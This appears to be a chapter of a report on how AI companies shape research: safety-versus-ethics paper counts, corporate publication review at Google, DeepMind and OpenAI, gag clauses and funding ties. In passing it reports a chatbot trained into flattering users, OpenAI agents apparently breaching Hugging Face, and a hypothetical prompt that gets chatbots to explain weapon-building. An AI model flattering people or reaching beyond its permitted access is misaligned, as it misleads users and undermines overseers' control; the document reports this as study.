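Later counts cover more papers but do not separate companies from universities. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research, defined as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%. In 2025 it overtook research on AI ethics, which includes discrimination, privacy and misinformation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covered 55,794 papers at three machine-learning conferences and found a similar rise, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

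Almost all of the new safety research examines models in isolation. Silva found that only 0.8% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. About 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

Silva argues from these results that the field has defined safety in a way that leaves out racism. The definitions explain some of the contrast because they class most work on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this, and also checked where papers on race appeared and how they described the harm, neither of which depends on the labels. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others had found that safety measures, such as filters for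 toxic language, worked badly for speakers of African American English.

Academics write most AI papers, so companies alone can hardly be responsible for this focus on the laboratory. Counts of conference papers may also be becoming a less reliable measure of companies' research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that companies are moving from conferences to self-published reports, which are quicker and cheaper.

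### Responsible AI before ChatGPT

An earlier comparison, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024), covers far more companies. Nur Ahmed, who led the study, had also measured industry's advantage in computing power and talent. The paper looks at "responsible AI", meaning research on AI's ethical, social and legal effects. It draws on about 6 million articles published between 2010 and 2022, most of them unrelated to AI. Some 680,000 of the articles came from 1,771 companies that held at least one AI patent, and 5.3 million came from 100 leading US universities.

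Ahmed and colleagues found that companies gave a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI than universities did. To identify responsible AI research, they trained a classifier on papers from three conferences that specialise in the subject. It was right in 92.4% of the 500 cases they checked by hand. The finding held when they instead used keywords suggested by experts or a Google language model.

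About a third of 519 companies that published AI research had work on responsible AI. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at leading general AI conferences but stayed between 20% and 23% at specialist conferences.

Companies varied widely around these averages. Most published no responsible-AI research, but IBM, Google and Microsoft published it at rates similar to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the specialist conferences had at least one company author. A few large companies were therefore among the most influential contributors to the field.

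Ahmed and colleagues also compared the topics of 391 papers written only by company researchers with those of 10,408 written only by academics. Company researchers wrote more about explaining models' decisions, improving their performance and making algorithms fair, while academics wrote more about human rights, the environment and moral questions. Both groups were interested in privacy. They chose much the same topics in ordinary AI research, so the difference seems to be specific to responsible AI.

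Fairness was one of the companies' main subjects in these data, whereas Strauss and colleagues found that companies had largely left bias to universities. Companies' interests may have changed as they moved from building systems that score loan or job applicants to building chatbots. The two studies also cover different companies. Ahmed and colleagues' main comparison uses the 100 companies with the most AI papers, which include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

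### Do patents show what reaches products?

A published paper may never be used, so Ahmed and colleagues looked for citations of responsible-AI research in companies' patents. Patents cite earlier work relevant to an invention, including scientific papers. For example, an IBM patent for detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites several papers on responsible AI.

Patents rarely cited papers on responsible AI. In a database of more than 32 million citations from US patents to scientific papers, Ahmed and colleagues found that patents had cited 88 company papers on responsible AI and 7,532 on conventional AI. For university papers, the figures were 396 and 15,236. AI patents cited only three responsible-AI papers from companies and 17 from universities.

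These totals may exaggerate the neglect, because responsible AI is a small field. Universities in the study wrote at least 10,408 papers on it, so patents cited at most about 4% of them, compared with about 3% of all university papers in the data. The true figure for responsible AI could be well below 4%, because the 396 cited papers include some from a broader keyword search. Still, the field's size explains much of the difference between 396 and 15,236.

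The data on AI patents end in 2018, the first year for which the study has papers from the specialist conferences. A patent building on one of those papers would appear in the results only if its inventor had read the new paper, built on it and obtained the patent almost at once.

Even with newer data, patents would be a poor measure of how research affects products. Research may lead a company to delay a launch or refuse a customer, and it cannot patent those decisions as it could a method for detecting bias. Companies also use research without patenting anything, as IBM did when it released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness. Ahmed and colleagues give other examples, including an ethics office at Salesforce, and acknowledge that patent citations miss them.

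A patent count could miss much of the effect that responsible-AI research has on products. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and companies then built it into their chatbots because it also made the answers more helpful. The low patent counts are reasonable evidence that responsible-AI research seldom leads to patented inventions, but weak evidence about whether it has changed how chatbots behave.

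### Why the topics differ

Strauss and colleagues give two reasons why companies neglect harms that occur after deployment. The first is that research on such harms could hurt sales or attract regulators. The second is that companies focus on catastrophic risk, where the model itself is seen as the source of danger, and this encourages researchers to study it in the laboratory. But companies may also have a comparative advantage in studying models, because they own the most capable ones and have the chips to retrain them, while universities have doctors, lawyers and philosophers who can study the effects on people.

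*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives some support to the commercial explanation. It reviews 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, work that also improves the product. None dealt with the dangers of several AI systems interacting, or with ways to limit the damage from a model that its developer cannot trust.

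However, another 24% of the papers studied what happens inside a model, and this research has less obvious commercial value. Delaney and colleagues suggest that safety research can also improve a company's reputation or help it comply with regulation. Those motives are plausible, but together with commercial usefulness they could explain almost any choice of topic after the fact.

Research on social media suggests a more specific commercial explanation, that companies may prefer to study harms caused by users because they can do so without admitting that their products are at fault. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that industry ties were unusually common in papers on the sharing of misinformation, which can be blamed on users, and scarcer in papers on how the platforms themselves work. Strauss and colleagues similarly complain that AI companies' risk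 reports concentrate on criminals and other malicious users and contain little about harm from ordinary commercial use.

It is harder to judge whether companies focus on catastrophic risk. Staff at frontier companies seem to worry more than academics about AI that improves itself, and early alignment research grew partly out of fears about superintelligence. But Silva found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling untrustworthy models. Someone who fears catastrophe could reasonably see alignment and research into models' inner workings as the best ways to prevent it, so a paper's topic is often weak evidence of its authors' motives.

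Strauss and colleagues also say that concern about catastrophe spread to universities through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If so, that would help explain why companies and universities both neglect deployed products, but would explain less about why companies neglect some harms more than universities do.

Comparative advantage explains companies' work on alignment and universities' work on medicine and human rights well. It does not explain why companies publish so little about how people use their products, because their advantage is greatest there. They have users' conversations, complaints and records of failures, which outside researchers can seldom obtain. Anthropic has even built a tool, Clio, that finds patterns in people's conversations with Claude while protecting their privacy, although Strauss and colleagues note that it leaves out businesses that use the model through an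 API.

The commercial explanation is therefore most convincing for research on deployed products, where companies hold the evidence but could lose money by publishing it. Privacy is also an obstacle, but it would not prevent a company from publishing totals. Universities are freer to publish such findings but have much less data, which is probably a large part of why their own share is only 6%.

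## Who decides what company researchers may publish?

Company researchers who discover a harm usually need their employer's permission to publish their findings. In a process called publication review, the company approves the paper, asks for changes or refuses. This happens before a journal or conference sees the paper, so outsiders seldom learn what the reviewers changed and hardly ever hear about the papers they stopped. Most of the evidence about publication review comes from people who were unhappy with a decision, which probably makes the process look worse than it usually is.

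### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru was technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. She was known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour, and her team's work often challenged mainstream AI practice, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google had therefore tolerated critical research for some time before the dispute that ended her job there.

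The argument was about a paper on large language models that Gebru and several Google colleagues had written with outside academics. Its title, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", compares a language model to a parrot that strings words together without understanding them. The authors asked whether a model could be too big. According to VentureBeat's *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality*, they argued that it was inherently risky to train on more text than anyone could document.

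Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, according to Fortune (2020). Wikipedia's article *Timnit Gebru* says managers would also have accepted removing the names of all the Google authors. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper fell short of the company's standards and ignored recent work on reducing the problems it described.

Dean and Gebru also disagree about how she left. Dean said that she had told Google she would resign unless it met her conditions, which included telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and that he had accepted her resignation. Gebru said that she never offered to resign and that Google had fired her. She believed it did so to discourage other employees from speaking up, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. They may be describing the same exchange, since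 an employer who doesn't intend to meet an employee's conditions for staying can interpret them as a resignation.

Reviewers often make Dean's complaint about missing research, but they normally ask the authors to add it. Almost any paper leaves something out, so a company that may block papers on this ground can block nearly any it dislikes. A specialist conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. Its reviewers evidently thought the research good enough, although they did not have to consider what it would mean for Google to have its name on the paper.

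About 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 outside supporters signed a letter that called the episode "unprecedented research censorship". Some academics began refusing to review Google's papers, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). This is one of the few ways academics can penalise a company, because its researchers need outside reviewers to get into journals and conferences. But a boycott mainly hurts those researchers, who have little say over the company's publication rules.

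### From draft to publication

In late December 2020, a few weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described Google's review process, using internal messages and interviews with researchers. All papers went through a standard check for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Earlier that year, Google had added a "sensitive topics" review, which asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as facial analysis or the categorisation of people by race or gender. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) lists other sensitive topics, including the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

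Google could still ask for changes after a paper had passed these checks. Shortly before the publication of a study on recommendation systems, which YouTube relies on, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they need not "hide from the real challenges", so the request was to soften the paper rather than suppress it. In *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, Hasnain quotes a passage of the Reuters report, according to which the draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, produce unfair results and contribute to political polarisation. The published version was more favourable.

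Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. That is few for a company that publishes so many papers, but Reuters could count only the cases it heard about. The evidence for these cases is fairly strong because reporters read some of the messages and didn't rely only on people's memories. Google declined to comment.

Peer review, which journals and conferences use to check papers, works differently, and so do the reports that companies publish on their own websites.

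| | Company publication review | Academic peer review | Report on a company's own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reads the draft** | Managers, sometimes with lawyers, policy staff and publicity staff | Specialists whom the journal or conference chooses, usually anonymous | Anyone the company chooses |
| **Usual objections** | Trade secrets, legal risk, tone, quality | Errors, weak evidence, missing research, lack of novelty | Anything the company chooses |
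| **After a refusal** | The author cannot publish without breaking the employer's rules | The author can try another journal or post the paper online | The public never sees the report |

Peer reviewers miss errors and can be hostile to unfashionable ideas. But another journal can still accept a paper that one has rejected, and a reviewer can't fire its author. Peer review also can't correct a company's refusal to publish, because reviewers see only the papers the company has already approved. A company's peer-reviewed papers may all be sound and still give a misleading picture of what its researchers found.

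Reports on a company's own site can be quicker and more detailed than journal articles, and outsiders can criticise them as soon as they appear. However, the company chooses the tests, the wording and the publication date. Some researchers think these reports are replacing conference papers. An increase in them would give readers more information about the newest models, but less assurance that anyone independent had checked it.

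A company can also decline to be associated with a researcher's paper. In 2022 Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, and colleagues at Oxford published a peer-reviewed paper arguing that AI could one day wipe out humanity. DeepMind distanced itself from the work, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. Hutter also had an honorary post at the Australian National University. Researchers with a second affiliation may be able to publish under that affiliation when their colleagues cannot, though readers then have one less sign that the author works for a company.

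### The embargo at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Researchers needed several approvals before they could publish, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report. The six-month embargo applied to generative AI papers that the company considered strategic. The newspaper relied on seven unnamed current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

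The scientists made the more serious allegation that DeepMind had held back results in which Google's models performed worse than others. They also said it had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A wish to hide Google's own faults would not explain holding back the OpenAI research. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or worried that criminals would use the weaknesses. If both allegations are true, its reviewers were probably cautious about anything that might cause trouble, including bad news about Google.

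DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. Its reply did not confirm or deny the claim about unflattering results.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules ended "an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily again. AlphaFold is an imperfect example, because the embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI and a protein model reveals little about Google's chatbots. Her company also benefits from research that others publish freely, but so do most universities.

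DeepMind continued to publish on the most serious risks. In the same week as the Financial Times report, it released a 145-page safety paper in which it acknowledged that human-level AI could cause "severe harm", including threats to humanity's existence, according to Fortune (2025). DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg co-wrote it. The paper is weak evidence against the allegation, because warnings about future systems in general hurt a company much less than proof that its current model is worse than a rival's.

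Some research may have gone unpublished because the researchers had other work. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) was the first major update in nearly two years on DeepMind's main team for existential risk. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team now concentrated more on "landing things in production", meaning getting its safety methods into the models people use. Such work may protect users better than another paper would, but outsiders would see less of it.

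### Did the rules drive researchers away?

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, according to the data company Zeki. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, says the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

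The coincidence is poor evidence that the rules caused the decline. A ratio of hires to departures also falls when a company hires fewer people. If departures had stayed level and hiring had dropped by five-sixths, Zeki would have found the same change. The figures also start in 2023, the same year that Google merged its AI laboratories and introduced its first limits on publishing, so the effect of the rules cannot be separated from that of everything else.

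Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including large cash offers from rivals, poor morale, frustration at Google's position in the race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before their stock-market listings. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes models that had fallen behind the best American ones. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 60% joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which compete with Google and have their own secrets. That also makes it less likely that the publication rules were the main reason people left.

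The rules may still have mattered to a minority. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Publishing was part of why these researchers worked at DeepMind, and a high salary may not have made up for losing it.

### Economic research at OpenAI

The allegations about OpenAI concern findings that would embarrass the company without revealing how its models work. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "guarded" about publishing negative results from its economic research team, such as evidence on the jobs AI might replace. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that, according to four unnamed sources, at least two employees had left because of this.

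The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Some later accounts made the stronger claim that his team had become a propaganda arm. The description of his message comes from WIRED's unnamed sources.

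Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's side in a memo shortly after Cunningham left. He wrote that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. A company that makes a technology has more responsibility to fix its effects than a university that only studies them. But building a solution takes much longer than publishing a result, and other people might find a solution sooner if they knew about the problem.

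OpenAI's reporting lines gave outsiders another reason for suspicion. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* explains that the economists worked under Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist, who reported to Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. Their findings therefore went to an executive whose job was to protect OpenAI's standing with governments and the public, though this does not prove that he interfered with any study. In August 2026, Google similarly moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access and independence.

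In April 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun made more specific allegations in the New York Times. Anonymous sources told her that Lehane had stopped or sidelined research on five subjects:

- the environmental effects of AI
- differences between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- differences between its use in cities and in the countryside
- its influence on users' career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

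Lehane replied on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". According to Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, he did not deny giving some research a lower priority. An anonymous source said OpenAI's rule was to release nothing about a problem until it had a solution.

Saunders calls the sidelined work suppression, but stopping a study before it has a result is different from hiding the result. Any research department drops projects, and Saunders concedes that long-run forecasts about such a young technology may be premature. Lehane's distinction fits the forecasting project well but not the others, because how many women use ChatGPT and how much electricity it consumes are practical questions that OpenAI is unusually well placed to answer.

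OpenAI's own policy proposals also depend on this kind of evidence. In the same month as Sun's article, the company suggested safety-net payments that would start automatically once measured job losses passed a set level. Governments would need good data to choose that level, and some of the most useful data would come from companies like OpenAI.

Miles Brundage complained under his own name about OpenAI's publication review. He had led its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. OpenAI disbanded the team when he left in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage wrote that so many people examined OpenAI's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him. He also wanted more time for problems that affect the whole industry. His account is better evidence than an anonymous one, but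 it describes a slow process and does not accuse anyone of hiding bad news. A slow process can still keep bad news from being published, because researchers learn which subjects will take months to clear and choose others.

Managers can also stop research by denying it resources. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been moving staff and computing power from experimental projects to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left that January after managers repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources, according to The American Bazaar. He wanted to build models that keep learning over time, which has little to do with public harm. But any project that needs a company's chips can be stopped this way, before there is a paper to review.

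### What researchers may say in public

Contracts may also forbid researchers from speaking about findings they cannot publish. A confidentiality agreement covers information that the company has not made public, while a non-disparagement agreement covers criticism, even when it is based entirely on public facts. The need to protect trade secrets therefore cannot justify a non-disparagement agreement.

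In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, gave Vox's reporter the details. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements.

The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, according to *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024). They did not think the public could rely on companies to share it voluntarily, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports. They asked companies to let current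 and former employees raise concerns about risk with the public, while still protecting trade secrets. The request was fairly modest, though people would often disagree about whether information should be disclosed as a safety concern or protected as a trade secret.

In November 2026, DeepMind staff told the Washington Post that their contracts barred them from criticising the company even after they left. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The staff quoted were anonymous. Google did not dispute that the clause existed. It said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff. It had begun removing the clause from new contracts but had not changed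 the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

The clause may not be enforceable, and whistleblower laws protect some disclosures regardless of the contract, but the clause can still keep people quiet. Someone who sees a 2% chance of a $500,000 claim faces an expected cost of $10,000, and considerable worry, for a public comment that earns them nothing. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose very little by releasing everyone from it.

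Not all company researchers are so constrained. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Few companies would choose to advertise that they have no plan, although some people dismissed this as marketing. Hubinger is a senior figure whom Anthropic would not want to lose, so his freedom to speak is weak evidence of what a junior engineer could risk.

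### When is secrecy justified?

Companies pay for research partly to get ahead of their rivals. OpenAI used Google's published work on the transformer to build the GPT models that later threatened Google's search business. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* presents DeepMind's new rules as an attempt to avoid repeating this. If competitors can copy every discovery immediately, companies have less reason to pay for basic research, and everyone eventually has less of it. A six-month delay is a reasonable compromise as long as the paper is then published.

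Publication can also help criminals. Suppose researchers find a prompt that makes several chatbots explain how to build a weapon. If they publish it immediately, anyone can use it before the developers fix their models. The standard answer in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the developer first, allow time for a fix and then publish. This is harder with AI models because a fix may require retraining, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some details should therefore probably stay secret for longer than they would in ordinary software, though secrecy also keeps them from people who could build defences.

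Companies can use trade secrecy and the risk of misuse as cover for withholding research, since outsiders rarely see what has been withheld. When outsiders do learn something about it, they can check whether the stated reason fits. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a training method but a poor reason to withhold the finding that a chatbot gives teenagers bad career advice, because that finding would not help a rival build anything. If the danger is misuse, the company can usually disclose that a weakness exists and how serious it is without explaining how to exploit it. The reason for withholding should also stop applying once the developer has fixed the fault or rivals have made the same discovery.

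Chatterji's team at OpenAI published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. If OpenAI can share this favorable finding without harming its business, it would struggle to argue that figures on jobs lost are too sensitive to publish. It could still argue that those figures are less reliable, because time saved is easier to measure than jobs that employers never advertised. Outsiders could judge that argument only if OpenAI published its methods or let independent economists examine the data.

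### Damaging findings that companies have published

Companies do publish research that makes their products look bad. In January 2026, Anthropic released a study in which some people had let Claude make very personal decisions for them and later regretted it. "You made me do stupid things," one of them told the model. In an Anthropic experiment, junior engineers who used Claude Code finished their tasks not much faster than those who did not, and understood the work less well when questioned afterwards. Saunders contrasts both studies with projects OpenAI reportedly sidelined.

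The engineering result is especially hard to explain as publicity. Programming is one of Anthropic's most important markets, and a manager deciding whether to buy Claude Code for new staff might well reconsider after reading that those staff would learn less.

OpenAI has also published unflattering work. Its joint trial with MIT found that the heaviest chatbot users ended up lonelier, and it published an account of how it had trained GPT-4o to flatter people. Users had already noticed the flattery by then, so OpenAI would have gained little by staying silent. The trial is better evidence of openness, because few people outside the company could have run it, OpenAI took part voluntarily, and the results supported critics of its main product.

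These studies show that companies publish some damaging findings, but outsiders don't know how many other studies they decided not to release. Saunders suggests that Anthropic's reputation depends partly on publishing bad results. If so, a company can sometimes profit from candour, at least when the findings are embarrassing rather than ruinous. Anthropic's openness has limits, though. In April 2026, the public learned about an internal survey of its employees only because somebody leaked it.

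## How much academic AI research has ties to companies?

Many university researchers rely on companies for money, equipment or data, though they do not need an AI company's permission to publish. Companies funded about one in ten papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. An older study of papers on AI's ethical and social effects found that 59% had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The second figure is much higher mainly because it counts authors' financial ties, while the first counts only funding for the papers themselves.

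### What each side gets

| Tie | What the researcher or university gets | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Pay for staff and students, equipment | Work on subjects that interest it, and credit for supporting science |
| Doctoral fellowship | A student's fees and living costs | Early contact with people it may want to hire |
| Computing credits | Free use of chips or models | Researchers who know its products and publish with them |
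| Part-time post | A second income and a view inside the company | Expertise, and the use of a professor's reputation |
| Shares | A profit if the company does well | An expert who wants it to succeed |
| Data access | Evidence that few other people have | Influence over who studies its users and what they can ask |
| Conference sponsorship | Cheaper events | Publicity and a place to recruit |

Companies already employ large research teams, but readers may suspect those teams of bias. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company can make research look more legitimate by funding academics, while keeping some control over which studies take place.

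Some of these ties give a company more power than others. A company can withdraw data or computing credits halfway through a project, but it cannot take back a grant it has already paid, though the researcher may hope for another. Shares can affect a researcher even if the company does nothing, since a professor with $200,000 of stock loses $20,000 when bad news lowers the price by 10%. A tie can also support work the company dislikes, such as when a researcher uses free credits to look for bias in its model.

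### Counting who paid for a paper

The one-in-ten figure comes from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), which examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences in Scopus, a database that collects funders' names mainly from papers' acknowledgements. One person looked up the most frequent funders and classed each as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. Software then searched the remaining names for matches. Despite the paper's title, this method counts companies of any size.

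Company funding was rare for most of the period. Companies funded 0.6% of papers in 1998 and less than 2% in 2015, but 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

These figures are probably too low. Authors sometimes forget to thank a funder or choose not to. They may not mention free computing power, data or models, which can be worth more than a small grant. Gnewuch and Ruas also counted a paper as unfunded when they could not tell what kind of organisation had paid for it. And a professor who owns shares in a company, or works there one day a week, has no reason to list it as a funder of an unrelated paper.

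The count includes papers by company employees, so it does not measure the share of academic papers with company money. It also leaves out NeurIPS, a large conference, because Scopus did not cover it.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Gnewuch and Ruas describe the 49,811 papers as dating from 1998 to 2022, and their table shows that companies funded 4,801 of them, or 9.6%. But companies funded less than 2% of papers in the early years and only about 11% at the peak, so the average could reach 9.6% only if more than four-fifths of the papers were published after 2015. The table's caption describes the 49,811 papers as coming from "the last five years", so most of them probably date from 2018 to 2022, and the longer trend must be based on a larger set. The paper's other totals do not resolve this. Its counts for the ten conferences add up to 51,233, but another table gives their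 sum as 114,090. The text also gives the industry share for 2018 to 2022 as both 9% and 10%, possibly because of rounding.

Papers with company funding seem to be disproportionately influential. Their median citation count was 86, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and ten for papers with no acknowledged funder. Companies may have improved the work by paying for it, or they may have picked researchers who were already successful.

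Gnewuch and Ruas make the difference look larger by reporting that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% in the other two groups. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the calculation favours small groups, and the industry-funded group is by far the smallest. The type of funding also accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% they report, because the correlation they give, 0.133, has to be squared.

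The title's claim of "greater insularity" is also doubtful. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average for all three groups. By the same measure, publicly funded papers and papers with no funding cited their own group even more.

### Counting authors' ties

Gnewuch and Ruas attribute the 59% figure to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades funding research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. They argued that technology companies similarly use academic funding to appear socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, affect which questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics who could be useful to them.

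The comparison with tobacco shows well how an industry can influence science without faking results. It is a weaker guide to motives, because technology companies also fund universities to train future employees and to get research they can use. Abdalla and Abdalla wanted universities to discuss when to accept company money and what conditions to set, but did not call for a ban. Their study is from 2020, before the release of ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic, so its figures may not describe academic funding today.

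Their figure covers a narrower subject than Gnewuch and Ruas's, but the way of counting probably matters more. A paper qualifies if any one of its authors has a tie, whether or not a company paid for that paper. The share rises further if past ties count. Suppose that 5% of researchers, chosen at random, receive company money in any given year:

| | This year | Past three years | Past ten years |
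|---|---|---|---|
| **One author has a tie** | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| **At least one of four authors has a tie** | 19% | 46% | 87% |

If a researcher has a 95% chance of receiving no company money in one year, the chance of receiving none in ten years is about 60%. For a paper with four authors, the chance that all four go ten years without company money is about 13%, so 87% of such papers would have a tie. Companies often fund the same people repeatedly, and co-authors often share a laboratory, so real figures would rise less steeply as more years and authors are counted. Even so, the same amount of money can produce a headline figure of 5% or one several times as large.

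Journals usually ask authors to declare only recent ties, often those from the past three years. These disclosable ties therefore fall between the extremes.

The better count depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a company paid for a particular study should look at the study's funding, since an internship eight years ago is weak evidence about a professor's latest results. Past ties matter more to an editor who needs a reviewer with no connection to Google. If nearly everyone in a field has worked for the company or taken its money, the editor may struggle to find one, even if most of those ties are harmless.

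### Public money and private donors

Up to 2022, governments and non-profits paid for far more AI research than companies did. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, 25,190 papers acknowledged a public or non-profit funder, more than five times as many as acknowledged a company. The most often acknowledged funders included the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and the British and German research councils.

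Public funding has since become less secure in the United States. The National Science Foundation supports much of the country's academic computer science. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the foundation's 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress rejected most of the cut and approved about $8.75 billion. The foundation also said in April 2025 that it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe free speech. Universities study misinformation much more than companies do, so a change in priorities could affect this research even if the total budget stays almost the same.

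It is too early to tell whether companies have replaced any lost public money. Their share of conference funding was falling when Gnewuch and Ruas's figures ended, and papers often appear a year or more after the grant that paid for them. Companies would have little commercial reason to take over research on misinformation.

Private donors may be a larger source of new money, at least for AI safety research. One of the main ones is the foundation Coefficient Giving. It funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and that depends on a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving depends on two stock-market listings. That would be more than four times the National Science Foundation's whole budget, though Coefficient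 Giving also supports causes unrelated to AI. Anthropic has since gone public, but its share price has been volatile, and donors would have less to give if it fell before they sold their shares.

Money of this kind ties researchers indirectly to AI companies. No company chooses the projects or pays the researchers, but the donors can give more when AI shares rise. Findings that led to strict limits on AI might therefore reduce the fortune that funds the researcher's next grant. Any single study probably has little effect, because few papers move a share price. Redwood's investigation also shows that donors can fund work that embarrasses a leading company. It is less clear whether the same donors would be as keen to fund an investigation of a company whose shares they held.

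### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

Donor ties have also caused trouble for the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel that would give governments an independent account of AI's benefits and risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel.

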